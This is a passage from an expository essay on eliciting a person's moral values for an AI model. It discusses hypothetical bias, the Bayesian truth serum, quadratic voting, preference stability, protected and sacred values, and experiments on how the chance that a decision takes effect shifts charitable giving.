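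Relative weights changed less than prices did. In the unpaid version, people valued an extra row of trees 41% more than in the clearest paid version, and they valued planting by a stream instead of a road 63% more. The ratio of the first value to the second therefore fell only from 1.28 in the paid version to 1.11 in the unpaid one. The estimates are imprecise, but an assistant that needs to know how Ana weighs hens against the climate may be able to rely on a survey even if all its prices are too high.

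### Hypothetical bias and its remedies

Hypothetical bias is the gap between answers to imagined offers and answers to real ones. The gap in Quebec was typical. In a 2005 meta-analysis of 28 studies, James Murphy and colleagues found that the median ratio of imagined to real values was 1.35, although some studies found ratios several times higher. An assistant can't correct Ana's answers by dividing them by 1.35, because the ratio varies widely between studies and nobody knows hers.

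To reduce the bias, some researchers ask people to swear an oath to answer honestly. Others remind people of their budget, or read them a script explaining that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay. Others ask afterwards how certain people are and count an uncertain yes as a no. If 60 out of 100 people say yes to a ban at 40 euros and 20 of them are unsure, the estimated support falls to 40%. The result depends heavily on how certain someone must be for their yes to count. Researchers can check that cut-off only against real payments, which don't exist when the good is a ban.

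Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed 56 articles that tested such remedies. They conclude that the remedies reduce the bias overall, though not in every case, and recommend that every choice experiment use at least one. But some of the studies compared only hypothetical choices made with and without the remedy. Such a comparison can show that an oath lowers the stated values, but not that it brings them closer to the true ones.

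The distinction matters because a remedy could overcorrect. Chopra and Vossler (2024), in *Are we doing more harm than good?*, note that most people who answer surveys about public goods think their answers have real consequences. If Ana already treats the question as a vote on a ban, she has a reason to tell the truth, and a script about how people exaggerate may lead her to state less than her real value. So the assistant should ask what effect she thinks her answer will have before deciding whether to correct it.

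### The Bayesian truth serum

Researchers who can't offer a sale or a vote could pay for honest answers if they had a way to tell which answers were honest. Paying people to agree with one another doesn't work, because they would report what they expect others to say. *Aggregation* describes a related failure among students who graded each other's work. Under one scoring rule, a student who gave every piece 80% could earn an accuracy score of 96% without reading any of them.

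In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which pays for answers that are more common than people predicted. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share who gave it / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. People earn a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions, so they have a reason to predict honestly too.

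The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about others. Suppose the question is whether someone would pay 2 euros more for uncaged eggs, and everyone starts out thinking that the share of shoppers who would is equally likely to be 60% or 20%. Ana would pay. By Bayes' rule, this makes her 75% confident in the higher figure, so she predicts that 50% of people will say yes. Her neighbour wouldn't pay, has only 33% confidence in the higher figure, and predicts 33%. If everyone is honest, the answers earn these scores:

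| Answer | If 60% would pay | If 20% would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% actual, 43% predicted: +0.34 | 20% actual, 36% predicted: −0.59 |
| No | 40% actual, 56% predicted: −0.34 | 80% actual, 63% predicted: +0.24 |

Ana expects to score about 0.11 (0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59) if she says yes and −0.19 if she says no. Her neighbour expects about 0.05 for an honest no and −0.28 for a false yes. Both do best by telling the truth, even though the researcher cannot check what either would pay.

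The proof assumes that there are many respondents, that they start with the same beliefs and learn from their own opinions in the same way, and that each expects the others to be honest. Ana may not meet these assumptions. If she belongs to an animal welfare group and knows that her views are unusual, she can learn little about other shoppers from her own opinion, and the serum could even reward her for lying. Few people could work out the scores, so in practice researchers tell respondents that honest answers score best and hope they believe it.

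Some evidence suggests that the truth serum helps. In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec reported a survey of more than 2,000 research psychologists about their own misconduct. Some learned that a donation to a charity of their choice would depend on their truth-serum score. Of that group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The true rate is unknown, but psychologists had little reason to confess to fraud they hadn't committed, so the higher figure is probably closer to it. The serum could make Ana's answer more honest, but the question would still have to include something she would give up before her answer could be used to measure a value's weight.

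### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl helped develop, gives people a reason to vote in proportion to how much they care about each issue. Each person has a budget of credits, and n votes on an issue cost n² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit and two cost 4.

Suppose Ana has 20 credits to spend on two proposals for her town's school kitchens, one for uncaged eggs and one for low-carbon eggs, and the first matters twice as much to her. If each vote cost 1 credit, she would do best to spend all 20 on uncaged eggs, and her ballot would show only which proposal she cared about more. Under the quadratic rule, she does best with 4 votes for uncaged eggs (16 credits) and 2 for low-carbon eggs (4 credits).

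To see why, suppose each vote has the same small chance p of changing the result. Then each vote on a proposal of weight w is worth p·w to her. If she has already bought n votes on it, one more takes roughly 2n credits. She should divide her credits so that one more vote gives the same value per credit on both proposals, which happens when n is proportional to w.

The ratio is right only if Ana thinks a vote is equally likely to matter on both proposals. If the uncaged-egg proposal is certain to win, she should spend all her credits on the other one. The value she places on each proposal also can't depend on whether the other passes. And voters mustn't collude, because one person spends 16 credits on 4 votes, while two friends who buy 2 each spend only 8 in total.

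Everyone also gets the same number of credits, so someone who cares mildly about both proposals may cast the same ballot as someone who cares passionately about both. The votes therefore show each person's relative weights but can't be compared between people. Voters could pay with real money instead, but that would favour the rich, as the pivotal tax does.

Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting in 2019 to decide which bills should get funding first. In a survey no outcome depends on the votes, so the limited budget of credits forces people to make trade-offs but gives them no reason to be honest. Quadratic voting may still work better than ratings. In two online experiments, Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues (2021) compared survey answers with choices that had real consequences for the participants. When people had enough credits, their quadratic votes matched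 those choices more closely than ratings on a five-point scale did.

### Asking the same question again

Ana's honest answer today is of limited use if she would honestly give a different one tomorrow. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs came up repeatedly, in varying order. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

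In the larger study, people almost never changed their minds about pairs on which nearly everyone agreed. On the three controversial pairs, they departed from their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. That is more than it sounds, because the most possible is 50%, even for someone who flips a coin. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly consistent.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for two models of different people. Some of the disagreement comes from the models, since agreement was only 89% for a simulated person who followed a fixed rule.

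Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models predicting the answers of the least stable people had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable, and for the least stable people the errors tended to grow over time. About two thirds of those who passed the attention checks didn't finish three sessions, so these figures may not hold for less patient people.

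Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice, and that they wavered most when the two patients were nearly equal by their own weights. An assistant can use this wavering to estimate a person's limit. If Ana always accepts a premium of 2 euros, never accepts 4, and accepts 3 about half the time, her limit is probably close to 3.

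Other changes are harder to interpret. In the 2025 study, many of the more stable participants relied increasingly on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they really thought, or they may have been tired of comparing eight features at a time. An assistant should follow Ana's change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but her choices look the same in both, so it would have to ask her why she changed.

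### Letting a program choose the questions

Asking everything several times is tedious, so researchers often use active learning, in which a program chooses each question based on earlier answers. Suppose the assistant knows that Ana's limit is between 0 and 8 euros. It asks about 4 euros, then about 2 or 6 depending on her answer, and after four questions the remaining range is 50 cents wide. A list would need 15 prices to be as precise.

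But suppose her limit is 3 and she wavers on the first question and says yes to 4. The assistant then asks about 6, 5 and 4.50. She truthfully says no each time, so it concludes that her limit is between 4 and 4.50 without ever asking about 3.

More sophisticated programs allow for mistakes but have similar weaknesses. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared two of them with randomly chosen questions, using simulated people who answered up to 50 questions. One program asked about the pair whose classification was most uncertain, and the other used a Bayesian model to find the most informative pair.

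Active learning did better than random questions while the simulated people kept the same weights. When their weights changed partway through, the result depended on how many features the choices had and how late the change came. With five features and a change after 10 questions, the Bayesian program was usually ahead of random questions again within 10 to 20 more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both programs often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse, because they chose later questions based on answers that no longer applied.

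The programs looked for a weighted sum, so they also lost most of their advantage when simulated people followed if-then rules instead, such as giving priority to anyone above a certain age. Ana would be following such a rule if she gave hens' welfare absolute priority.

Random mistakes did less damage. The Bayesian program still beat random questions when the simulated people had fixed weights and made mistakes only when two options were close, but neither program had much of an advantage when the weights varied from one question to the next. The inconsistent answers on close choices that Boerstler and colleagues found look like mistakes made with fixed weights, but the least stable people in the 2025 study seemed to shift their weights between sessions.

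These simulations show how active learning can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people, because the researchers chose the size and timing of the changes. A cautious assistant could let a program choose most of its questions and use the rest to try random prices and repeat questions Ana has already answered. If Ana answered the repeats differently, the assistant would know to distrust the sequence of questions it had followed.

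## Refusing every price: what a refusal can mean

Suppose the assistant offers Ana caged eggs at a discount of 1 euro, then 10, then 100, and she turns down all three. It asks what discount she would accept, and she won't name one. Price lists, random prices and repeated questions are all ways to find the discount at which she switches from no to yes, so if she never switches, none of them can measure how much weight she gives to avoiding caged eggs.

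Refusals also spoil estimates for groups. About a third of respondents in the survey on cage bans would not give up the ban for any saving. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, point out that if a refusal means infinite value, one refusal makes the group's average infinite. If someone else places infinite value on cheap food, the group can't reach a decision. A researcher can instead report the median, which stays finite as long as fewer than half the respondents refuse, but this doesn't help an assistant whose only customer has refused.

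### Strict priority

Ana may have a lexicographic ordering, which ranks outcomes the way a dictionary ranks words, with the hens' welfare as the first letter and money as the second. If v is the welfare of the hens and m is her money, she prefers (v, m) to (v′, m′) whenever

v > v′, or v = v′ and m > m′

No finite w1 can represent Ana's refusal. If w1 were 1,000 euros, for example, she would switch to caged eggs for 1,001, but she would never switch.

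When welfare comes in degrees, even a score more flexible than a weighted sum can't represent Ana's preferences. Suppose hens can spend any share of the day outdoors, from 0 to 1, and Ana prefers a larger share to a smaller one regardless of the money involved. At each share, she prefers having 1 euro to having none, so her scores for those two outcomes are the ends of an interval. The intervals for different shares can't overlap, because every outcome with a larger share must score higher than every outcome with a smaller one. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so each share would need its own fraction, but there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions. This is the reasoning behind Debreu's result that no standard utility function fits such preferences.

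Offers of up to 100 euros can't distinguish strict priority from a high price, or one high price from another. Suppose Ana would switch for 150 euros, her neighbour would switch for 50,000, and her sister would never switch. All three refuse every offer up to 100, so their records are identical. An assistant that started with a probability for each possible weight would rule out everything below 100 but leave the relative odds of the higher weights unchanged, so its estimate above 100 would depend entirely on its initial assumptions.

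Unlike a high price, strict priority implies that Ana would also pay anything she has. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, in *Attending to Moral Values*, recount the objection that someone with an infinite value should spend all their time, effort and money on it. They add that even a parent who claims to put infinite value on a child presumably wouldn't break into a closed drug store to get a thermometer. So if Ana refuses to eat caged eggs for 100 euros but won't pay 5 euros to get some other hens out of cages, she doesn't give hens strict priority over money and must have some other reason to refuse the 100 euros.

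### Commitment and welfare

The economist Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, distinguished sympathy from commitment. Ana acts from sympathy if she turns down the eggs because the thought of caged hens upsets her and so lowers her own welfare. She acts from commitment if she turns them down because she thinks buying them is wrong, even though she would be better off with the discount.

The difference matters for pricing because economists usually treat willingness to accept as the least money that would make up for a loss. If Ana's loss is distress, enough money might make up for it. If she acts from commitment, she may have no such loss, since the discount would already leave her better off. A higher offer would then not address her reason for refusing.

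Sen didn't think commitment always overrides personal welfare. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog post on the essay, quotes his remark that a choice may be a compromise in which personal welfare is only one consideration. Ana might therefore refuse 100 euros and accept 10,000. That price would show the point at which she would compromise, but an assistant shouldn't treat it as a measure of how much happier uncaged hens make her.

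*Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes Sen's broader complaint that economists expect a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices. *Rational Fools* proposes a richer structure that includes metarankings, or rankings of preference rankings. Ana might rank a strict vegan's preferences above her own and wish she had them. An assistant could learn from this which way she wants to change. But a metaranking gives only an order, so it doesn't show how much she cares.

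The economist Robin Hanson defends the opposing view in *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences*, a reply to a book by Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that justice matters as well as satisfying people's preferences. Hanson answers that if people's moral choices meet some simple consistency conditions, they reveal preferences just as other choices do. If they don't, he treats the choices as the result of consistent preferences plus avoidable error. He adds that people with different moral preferences can make deals. For example, Ana could buy low-carbon eggs to please her neighbour if the neighbour bought cage-free eggs in return.

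Hanson and Sen disagree less than they seem to, because Hanson doesn't claim that moral preferences track the chooser's own welfare. His view is probably more useful for an assistant, which has to learn something from moral choices. But Ana may still have no price. A lexicographic ordering, in which no amount of money outweighs the moral concern, is consistent, so it counts as a preference in Hanson's sense. It is also unclear how to identify errors in her choices. If Ana refuses 100 euros to eat caged eggs one day and buys a cake made with them the next, either choice could be the mistake.

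### Rules about one's own acts

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that protected values come from rules about actions. On this account, Ana cares about whether she takes part in a transaction, and not just about what happens to the hens. Baron and Spranca predicted that people who refuse trade-offs would pay little attention to quantity, care especially about their own role, see the matter as a moral obligation, feel angry at the thought of a trade, and deny that anyone needs to make one. According to RAND's summary of the paper, all of these tendencies were associated with refusal across five studies.

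One of their questions concerned a share in a company that does something the respondent objects to, such as destroying forests. If the respondent doesn't buy the share, someone else will, so the purchase makes no difference to the forests. People with a protected value for forests say that they still shouldn't buy it. (The investors who bid more for generous companies, even though the charity got its money either way, showed a milder form of the same concern.)

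In 1996, Lim and Baron asked more than 200 students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States similar questions about 20 actions, such as logging old-growth forests and exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. For each action, students could say they didn't oppose it, opposed it unless the benefits were great enough, or opposed it under any circumstances. They chose the last answer 54.5% of the time, although the researchers had picked actions likely to provoke it.

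When students gave the absolute answer, 84% also said it was wrong to own any investment in a company or government that did this, compared with 51% when their opposition was conditional. Similarly, 83% of the absolute opponents and 58% of the conditional ones said there was an obligation to try to stop it. But only 36% of the absolute opponents thought it would be worse if twice as many people did it, compared with 50% of the conditional ones. If a protected value were just a stronger version of an ordinary one, we would expect the absolute opponents to care more about how many people did it. Still, more than a third of them did care about this.

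We can add a rule of this kind to the simple model:

U = money + w1·v1 − r·a

Here v1 measures how hens actually fare, a is 1 if Ana buys caged eggs and 0 if she doesn't, and r is how much breaking her rule counts against an outcome, in euros. If she turns down a discount of d, the assistant learns that

r + w1·(harm her purchase would do) ≥ d

One carton probably makes very little difference to hens, so r could explain nearly all of her refusal. In that case, the assistant would learn almost nothing about w1 from it.

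A rule about acts can lead people to accept worse outcomes. Iliev and colleagues describe a dilemma in which opening a dam would wipe out 2 species of fish but save 20 others downstream. A fair number of people with protected values say they would leave it closed. *Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) reports three experiments in which people with protected values had a stronger bias against harmful acts relative to harmful omissions. Their refusal to open the dam is therefore a poor guide to how much they care about the fish.

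Other results point the opposite way. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, gave people environmental scenarios and found that protected values went with a preference for acting and were more likely to involve duties to act than prohibitions. According to a later review, *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, absolute duties to act are relatively rare because they could create infinite obligations. This seems right for a duty to help every hen, but Ana could feel an absolute duty to do something limited, such as vote for a ban. Iliev and colleagues conclude that people with protected values care about both acts and consequences, and that their answers depend on which of these they are attending to. So the assistant should ask Ana about both.

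Ana's answers may also depend on the alternatives. Berman and Kupor (2020) found that people become much more willing to do greater harm for greater benefits when they can't avoid doing some harm. If Ana needs eggs and the shop sells only two kinds, both from caged hens, she might buy the crueller kind for a discount, even though she would refuse caged eggs at any discount if cage-free eggs were available.

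### When the offer gives offence

Ana might also refuse because she finds the offer insulting. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, call a comparison or transaction taboo if it violates people's deeply held intuitions about a relationship and the values that go with it. They distinguish taboo trade-offs from comparisons that are merely difficult. Someone may struggle to price a wetland because they have never had to do it, but many people think that anyone who puts a price on a friendship isn't a true friend.

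They explain these taboos with a theory that people organise relationships in four ways: sharing things in common, ranking people by authority, keeping things even, and trading at a price. People can usually manage trade-offs within one of these ways but find trade-offs between them troubling. They tend to react worst when someone puts a market price on what a community shares. If Ana thinks of hens as fellow members of a community, an offer of money may offend her, though it wouldn't offend someone who thinks of them as farm equipment.

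Deliberating can make the offence worse. Iliev and colleagues describe a study by Tetlock's group in which people judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. They disliked an administrator who chose the money, and disliked him more if he had found the decision slow and difficult. When the choice was between two boys' lives, they preferred a slow decision. Ana may likewise refuse immediately because she would think less of herself if she stopped to work out a figure. This is a difficulty for the random-price method, which requires people to work out such a figure.

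The terms of the trade matter too. In another of Tetlock's studies, people who firmly opposed a market in organs learned that it would operate only to save lives that would otherwise be lost. They also learned that poor people would get financial help with transplants and protection from pressure to sell their own organs. After that, 40% of them changed their minds.

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) found that a better offer can even increase opposition. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All participants opposed the compromises in the survey, but only some ruled them out however great the benefit to their people. The researchers called this group moral absolutists. It included 46% of the settlers,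 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

Each participant read one version of a peace deal. In the basic version from one experiment, settlers would accept a Palestinian state and give up 99% of the West Bank. Another added a payment to Israel of $1 billion a year for 100 years. In a third, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. The Palestinian participants read similar deals.

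The material benefits reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people who weren't absolutists, but increased both among absolutists. Symbolic concessions by the other side cut the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters among absolutist settlers, and the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half among absolutist students.

The simple model can't explain why the money backfired, because in that model extra money never makes an outcome worse. Strict priority can't explain it either. A settler who gave land strict priority over money would reject both deals, but should still prefer losing the land for a billion dollars a year to losing it for nothing. The money probably changed what the deal meant to the absolutists, perhaps by turning a sacrifice for peace into a sale.

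The deals were imaginary, and people may have been suspicious of a deal that came with so much money. The researchers did check whether symbolic concessions worked by making peace seem more achievable, and found no sign of it. The assistant should watch how Ana reacts as its offers rise. If she has a high price, larger offers should make her less reluctant. If they make her angrier, the assistant should stop offering money.

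### An auction of personal values

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) used the random-price method to find out which values people would refuse to sell for real money. Paying people to act against their deepest values would have been unethical, so the researchers offered to buy signatures instead.

The 43 participants, 32 of whom were in a brain scanner, first read 62 pairs of opposing statements, one statement at a time. Some were trivial, such as "You are a Pepsi drinker", and others concerned belief in God or willingness to kill an innocent person. Participants then chose the statement in each pair that applied to them, and said whether there was any amount of money they would accept to disavow it for the rest of their lives.

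Participants learned about the auction only after choosing their statements. For each statement they had chosen, they could name a price between 1 and 100 dollars for signing the opposite statement, or they could opt out. A roll of two ten-sided dice set the offer. If the offer was higher than the asking price, the participant sold the answer at the offered price, and the opposite statement went into a document that the participant had to sign. The researchers paid each participant the average over all the statements, counting unsold statements as zero.

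On average, participants put 58.6% of their answers up for sale, with a range from 8.1% to 100%. Most responses were either an asking price of 1 dollar or a refusal to sell. In between, higher prices were less common than lower ones. People were least willing to sell statements about the sanctity of human life, especially the lives of children.

After 6 to 14 months, 28 of the scanned participants chose between the statements again. They gave the same answer 96.4% of the time for values they had refused to sell, and were less consistent about the others. They said they had decided based on right and wrong for 73% of the values they had refused to sell and 28% of those they had put up for sale. So the refusals mostly concerned lasting convictions, however strong or weak those convictions were.

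Berns and colleagues reasoned that if a sacred value were just a very large ordinary value, it should produce the most activity in brain regions that track how much things are worth. They found a different pattern when people first read the statements. Values that people later refused to sell went with more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which earlier studies had linked to moral judgement and rule retrieval respectively. Values that people put up for sale went with more activity in areas of the parietal cortex on both sides that were also more active when people weighed costs and benefits. The right amygdala responded most to the opposites of values that people refused to sell, which may reflect outrage.

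The prefrontal difference remained when the researchers excluded statements about illegal acts, so people weren't simply remembering the law. *The Conforming Brain and Deontological Resolve* (Pincus, LaViers and colleagues, 2014) repeated the auction with 77 new participants and found the same two peaks in prices, along with the same prefrontal difference among the 58 participants included in that analysis. In *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, supporters of a radical Islamist group in Barcelona showed less activity in regions linked to calculating costs when they considered fighting and dying for sacred values than for other values. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, warns against generalising from samples this extreme.

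The scans are some evidence that people retrieve a rule when they think about a sacred value. But the prefrontal region does more than retrieve rules, and these scans were taken while people read statements, before anyone had offered them money. They don't show what happens in the brain when a person turns down an offer.

The auction also measured how much money people wanted for signing a statement, which can differ greatly from how much the value matters to them. Someone might sign a statement that they are willing to kill for 1 dollar because signing it harms nobody. This could explain why people sold more answers than they had said they would, since the earlier question was about disavowing a value for life. Other people may have refused because they don't sign false statements. The participant who put only 8.1% of answers up for sale refused to sell 57 out of 62. Many of the statements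 were trivial, so it is hard to believe that all 57 answers expressed sacred values.

Berns and colleagues acknowledge that opting out could mean either that a participant would not sign at any price or that the money offered was not enough. The researchers averaged the payment over 62 statements, so even a roll of 100 would have added only about 1.61 dollars to a participant's earnings. Strictly, then, a refusal shows only that not signing was worth at least 1.61 dollars to the participant, although people may have been thinking of the full 100.

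Berns and colleagues think a higher limit would have made little difference, because few people named prices close to 100 dollars. But that pattern comes only from people who named a price, and the prices of those who refused could be distributed differently. Pincus and colleagues treated each refusal as a censored observation, meaning a price above 100 dollars. This is sensible if everyone has a price. If some people refused because they were following a rule or took offence at the offer, the method assigns them a price they may not have.

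### Telling the causes apart

Ana might also refuse every price because she wants to impress someone or get a better offer. Baron and Leshner note that negotiators often use false claims of protected values as ploys, but they don't think posturing explains most refusals in surveys. Lim and Baron's results support this. Students who gave the absolute answer were somewhat more likely than conditional opponents to think it was all right to exaggerate one's opposition in public (50% against 43%), but the difference went the other way for almost half of the actions. Still, other people's opinions do affect prices. Pincus and colleagues told participants how many earlier participants had agreed with them, and nearly all tended to ask for more money when more had agreed.

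Or Ana may not have thought the matter through. Baron and Leshner compare some absolute claims to agreeing that all apples are red without thinking of a green one. Someone who says she would never trade life for money might still cross a street to pick up a large cheque, at some risk to her life.

Several of these causes can operate at once, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others. The assistant can vary who sees Ana's answer or how likely it is to take effect, and ask her about counterexamples and small risks.

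| Possible cause of Ana's refusal | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Her price is above the highest offer | She hesitates more as the offers rise, and eventually accepts one |
| She gives hens strict priority over money | She refuses every offer and also spends all the money she can on hens, even for tiny improvements |
| She has a rule about her own acts | She refuses even when her purchase would make no difference to any hen, and the number of hens hardly affects her answer |
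| The exchange offends her | Larger sums make her angrier, but she would eat caged eggs for a reason other than money, such as to avoid wasting food |
| She is putting on a display or bargaining | She names a price when nobody else will see it, or when she learns that holding out won't get her a better offer |
| She has overstated her view without reflection | She withdraws her refusal after thinking of a case in which the trade would be worthwhile |

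## How duty and reputation distort truthful mechanisms

The random-price method rewards a truthful answer because a false one can only make Ana miss good deals or accept bad ones. That reasoning works if she cares only about outcomes, such as what happens to the hens and how much money she has afterwards, and doesn't mind saying "40 euros". If she thinks it is wrong to name a price for cruelty, or cares what people will think of her number, her best answer may differ from her true limit.

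A rule against eating eggs from caged hens doesn't cause this problem. Suppose Ana would eat them for a discount of 40 euros, of which 30 makes up for breaking her rule and 10 for the harm to hens. She breaks the rule only if the deal goes through, so she should include the 30 euros and name 40. But if her rule is against agreeing to such deals, she breaks it as soon as she names a price, even if the computer then draws a lower discount and she never eats the eggs.

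### Why the probability shouldn't matter

Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, devised a way to detect such motives. Suppose Ana has 20 francs, writes down how much of it she will give to a charity, and seals her answer in an envelope. With probability p, called the implementation probability, the researchers open the envelope and carry out her decision. Otherwise they shred it unread, and the charity gets an amount they fixed in advance.

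If Ana cares only about outcomes, p shouldn't affect what she writes. Her expected utility is

p · u(outcome of her gift) + (1 − p) · u(fixed outcome)

Her gift appears only in the first term, and p multiplies that whole term. So the gift that is best when p is 1 is best at every p above zero. Likewise, Ana's best vote on the cage ban didn't depend on how likely it was to change the result.

People often violate expected utility theory, so Chen and Schonger prove the result from a weaker assumption, first-order stochastic dominance. Roughly, replacing one of a lottery's prizes with a better one makes the lottery better, and replacing it with an equally good one doesn't make it worse. Suppose Ana writes 2 francs instead of 5 when p is 1/2. If she preferred the outcome of giving 5, she would have written 5, because that would be the same lottery with a better prize. So she must like the outcome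 of giving 2 at least as much, which makes 2 at least as good a choice as 5 at every other p.

Pure rule-followers don't respond to p either. Chen and Schonger model them with a lexicographic preference in which duty comes first and outcomes only break ties. Kant, their example of this type, held that a person must not lie even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. If Ana has a strict duty to give at least 5 francs and would rather keep the rest, she writes 5 whatever p is.

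But p does matter to someone who trades duty off against outcomes. Suppose Ana's utility is

u = own money + 2 ln(d)

where d is the amount she writes down. The second term is the value she places on having decided to give d, and she gets it even if the researchers shred the envelope. Leaving out whatever doesn't depend on d, she maximises

p · (20 − d) + 2 ln(d)

Writing one more franc costs her p francs on average and adds about 2/d to the second term. The two are equal when d = 2/p, so she writes 2 francs when p is 1, 4 when p is 1/2, and all 20 when p is 1/10. If the second term had measured the charity's income instead, p would have multiplied it too, and she would have written 2 francs whatever the value of p.

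As p falls, people with both motives generally move towards the gift they would make from duty alone. In this example duty always calls for a larger gift, but someone whose duty is to give exactly a tenth would move towards a tenth, and might therefore give less. If the gift changes with p, we can reject both pure types (as long as people respect dominance). If it doesn't, people could still have both motives, because either motive alone might lead them to give the same amount.

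A hypothetical question is the extreme case, with p equal to zero. The outcome has no weight, so only duty determines the answer. This could partly explain hypothetical bias, and it suggests that researchers who carry out only a few of their participants' answers have a milder version of the same problem.

Chen and Schonger point to a possible example outside the laboratory. In a 2009 study of bone marrow registries, Theodore Bergstrom and colleagues found that people from ethnic groups with a higher chance of being called on to donate were less likely to sign up. We would expect this if people feel a duty to sign up but would rather avoid surgery. But volunteers can back out later, and their chances of being called on were not assigned at random, so other differences between the groups could also explain the pattern.

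### The sealed envelopes

Chen and Schonger ran the envelope experiment in Zurich with 264 people aged 18 to 30. Most had 20 francs to divide between themselves and Doctors Without Borders. Participants first watched a demonstration of the shredder and the wheel that would decide which envelopes to open. Each person then learned the chance that their envelope would be opened, which was 3 in 16 for some and 15 in 16 for others.

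The researchers kept their word about the shredding, so they have data from only 71 envelopes. On average, people gave 25% of their money when their decision was likely to count and 38% when it was unlikely to. In a regression, the difference was significant only at the 10% level, although a test of medians gave a p-value of 0.04.

A larger experiment on an online labour platform let 902 participants share a 50-cent bonus with the Red Cross. The average gift rose steadily from 18% to 27% of the bonus as the chance that the decision would take effect fell from 100% to 1%. The trend was significant at the 5% level, or at the 10% level after adjustment for demographics and treatment. Here the researchers could see every answer, including the ones they didn't carry out, so some people may have been trying to impress them.

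Several other motives could produce the same pattern, and Chen and Schonger tested three of them.

Ana might want the charity's expected receipts to reach a certain amount, say 5 francs. Suppose p is 1/2. If the charity gets nothing when the researchers shred her envelope, she should write 10. If it gets all 20 francs when they shred it, it can already expect 10, so she should write 0. A lower p should raise gifts in the first version and reduce them in the second. In Zurich, gifts rose in both, from 28% to 40% and from 20% to 34%. Online, the estimated effects were also similar in the two versions, although neither was significant by itself.

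Or people might not think hard about a decision that probably won't count, and fall back on a habit such as splitting the money equally. But people in Zurich spent about as long on the decision at either probability. (Time is a crude measure of thought, and online the researchers could only time the whole session.)

The third possibility was that the numbers in the instructions influenced people. In one online version, the charity would get 10 cents if the decision didn't count, and 18% of people gave exactly 10 cents. When the researchers didn't mention an amount, 14% did, and the difference was not significant.

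The theorem also allows for people who care about lotteries themselves. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Social preferences or sacred values?*, describe someone who, given two unfair outcomes, prefers the lottery with the most even chances. For example, a parent with one concert ticket and two children might prefer to toss a coin. Such a person violates the dominance assumption, so their choices could depend on p even if they felt no sense of duty.

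Self-image raises a more serious objection. Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, review evidence that people learn who they are partly by watching what they do, and that this affects even private decisions and anonymous surveys. Shredding Ana's envelope hides her answer from everyone else, but she still knows what she wrote. She can write a large number at little expected cost and feel generous. Chen and Schonger argue that self-image and duty are conceptually different, but their experiments don't separate the two. This may not matter much for an assistant, because in either case the extra francs reflect how Ana feels about her answer and reveal little about how much she values what the charity does.

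### Does the effect appear elsewhere?

Other experiments on random payment give mixed results. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, asked 1,195 people in Britain to split 1 pound with a stranger. Paying everyone, one person in ten, or nobody made no significant difference. When they repeated the experiment with 5 pounds and 308 people, those certain of payment became more selfish, while the other two groups hardly changed. That fits the idea that people are generous partly out of duty or concern for their image, and that being generous costs them little when their answer probably won't count.

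In *Pay a lot to a few instead of a bit to all!*, Mitani and Hanaki (2025) had over 1,300 Japanese participants decide how much to donate to UNICEF, with chances of payment as low as 1%. The chance of payment made no difference when about 1 dollar was at stake, but it did at about 10 dollars. They appear to say that donations fell once payment became uncertain, which would be the opposite of the Zurich result, but their wording is ambiguous. They add that meta-analyses show no clear difference between random and certain payment, but that these include few experiments of the relevant kind.

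*On the Validity of Probabilistic (and Cost-Saving) Incentives in Dictator Games* reports that when researchers paid only some of the participants, gifts no longer had the expected associations with other measures of generosity. So even if the average gift stays the same, a low chance that a choice will be carried out may make that choice less informative about the person who made it.

The theorem is hard to dispute, but these results leave the size of the effect in doubt, so correcting Ana's answers by the percentages from Zurich would be a mistake.

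### When naming a price is the problem

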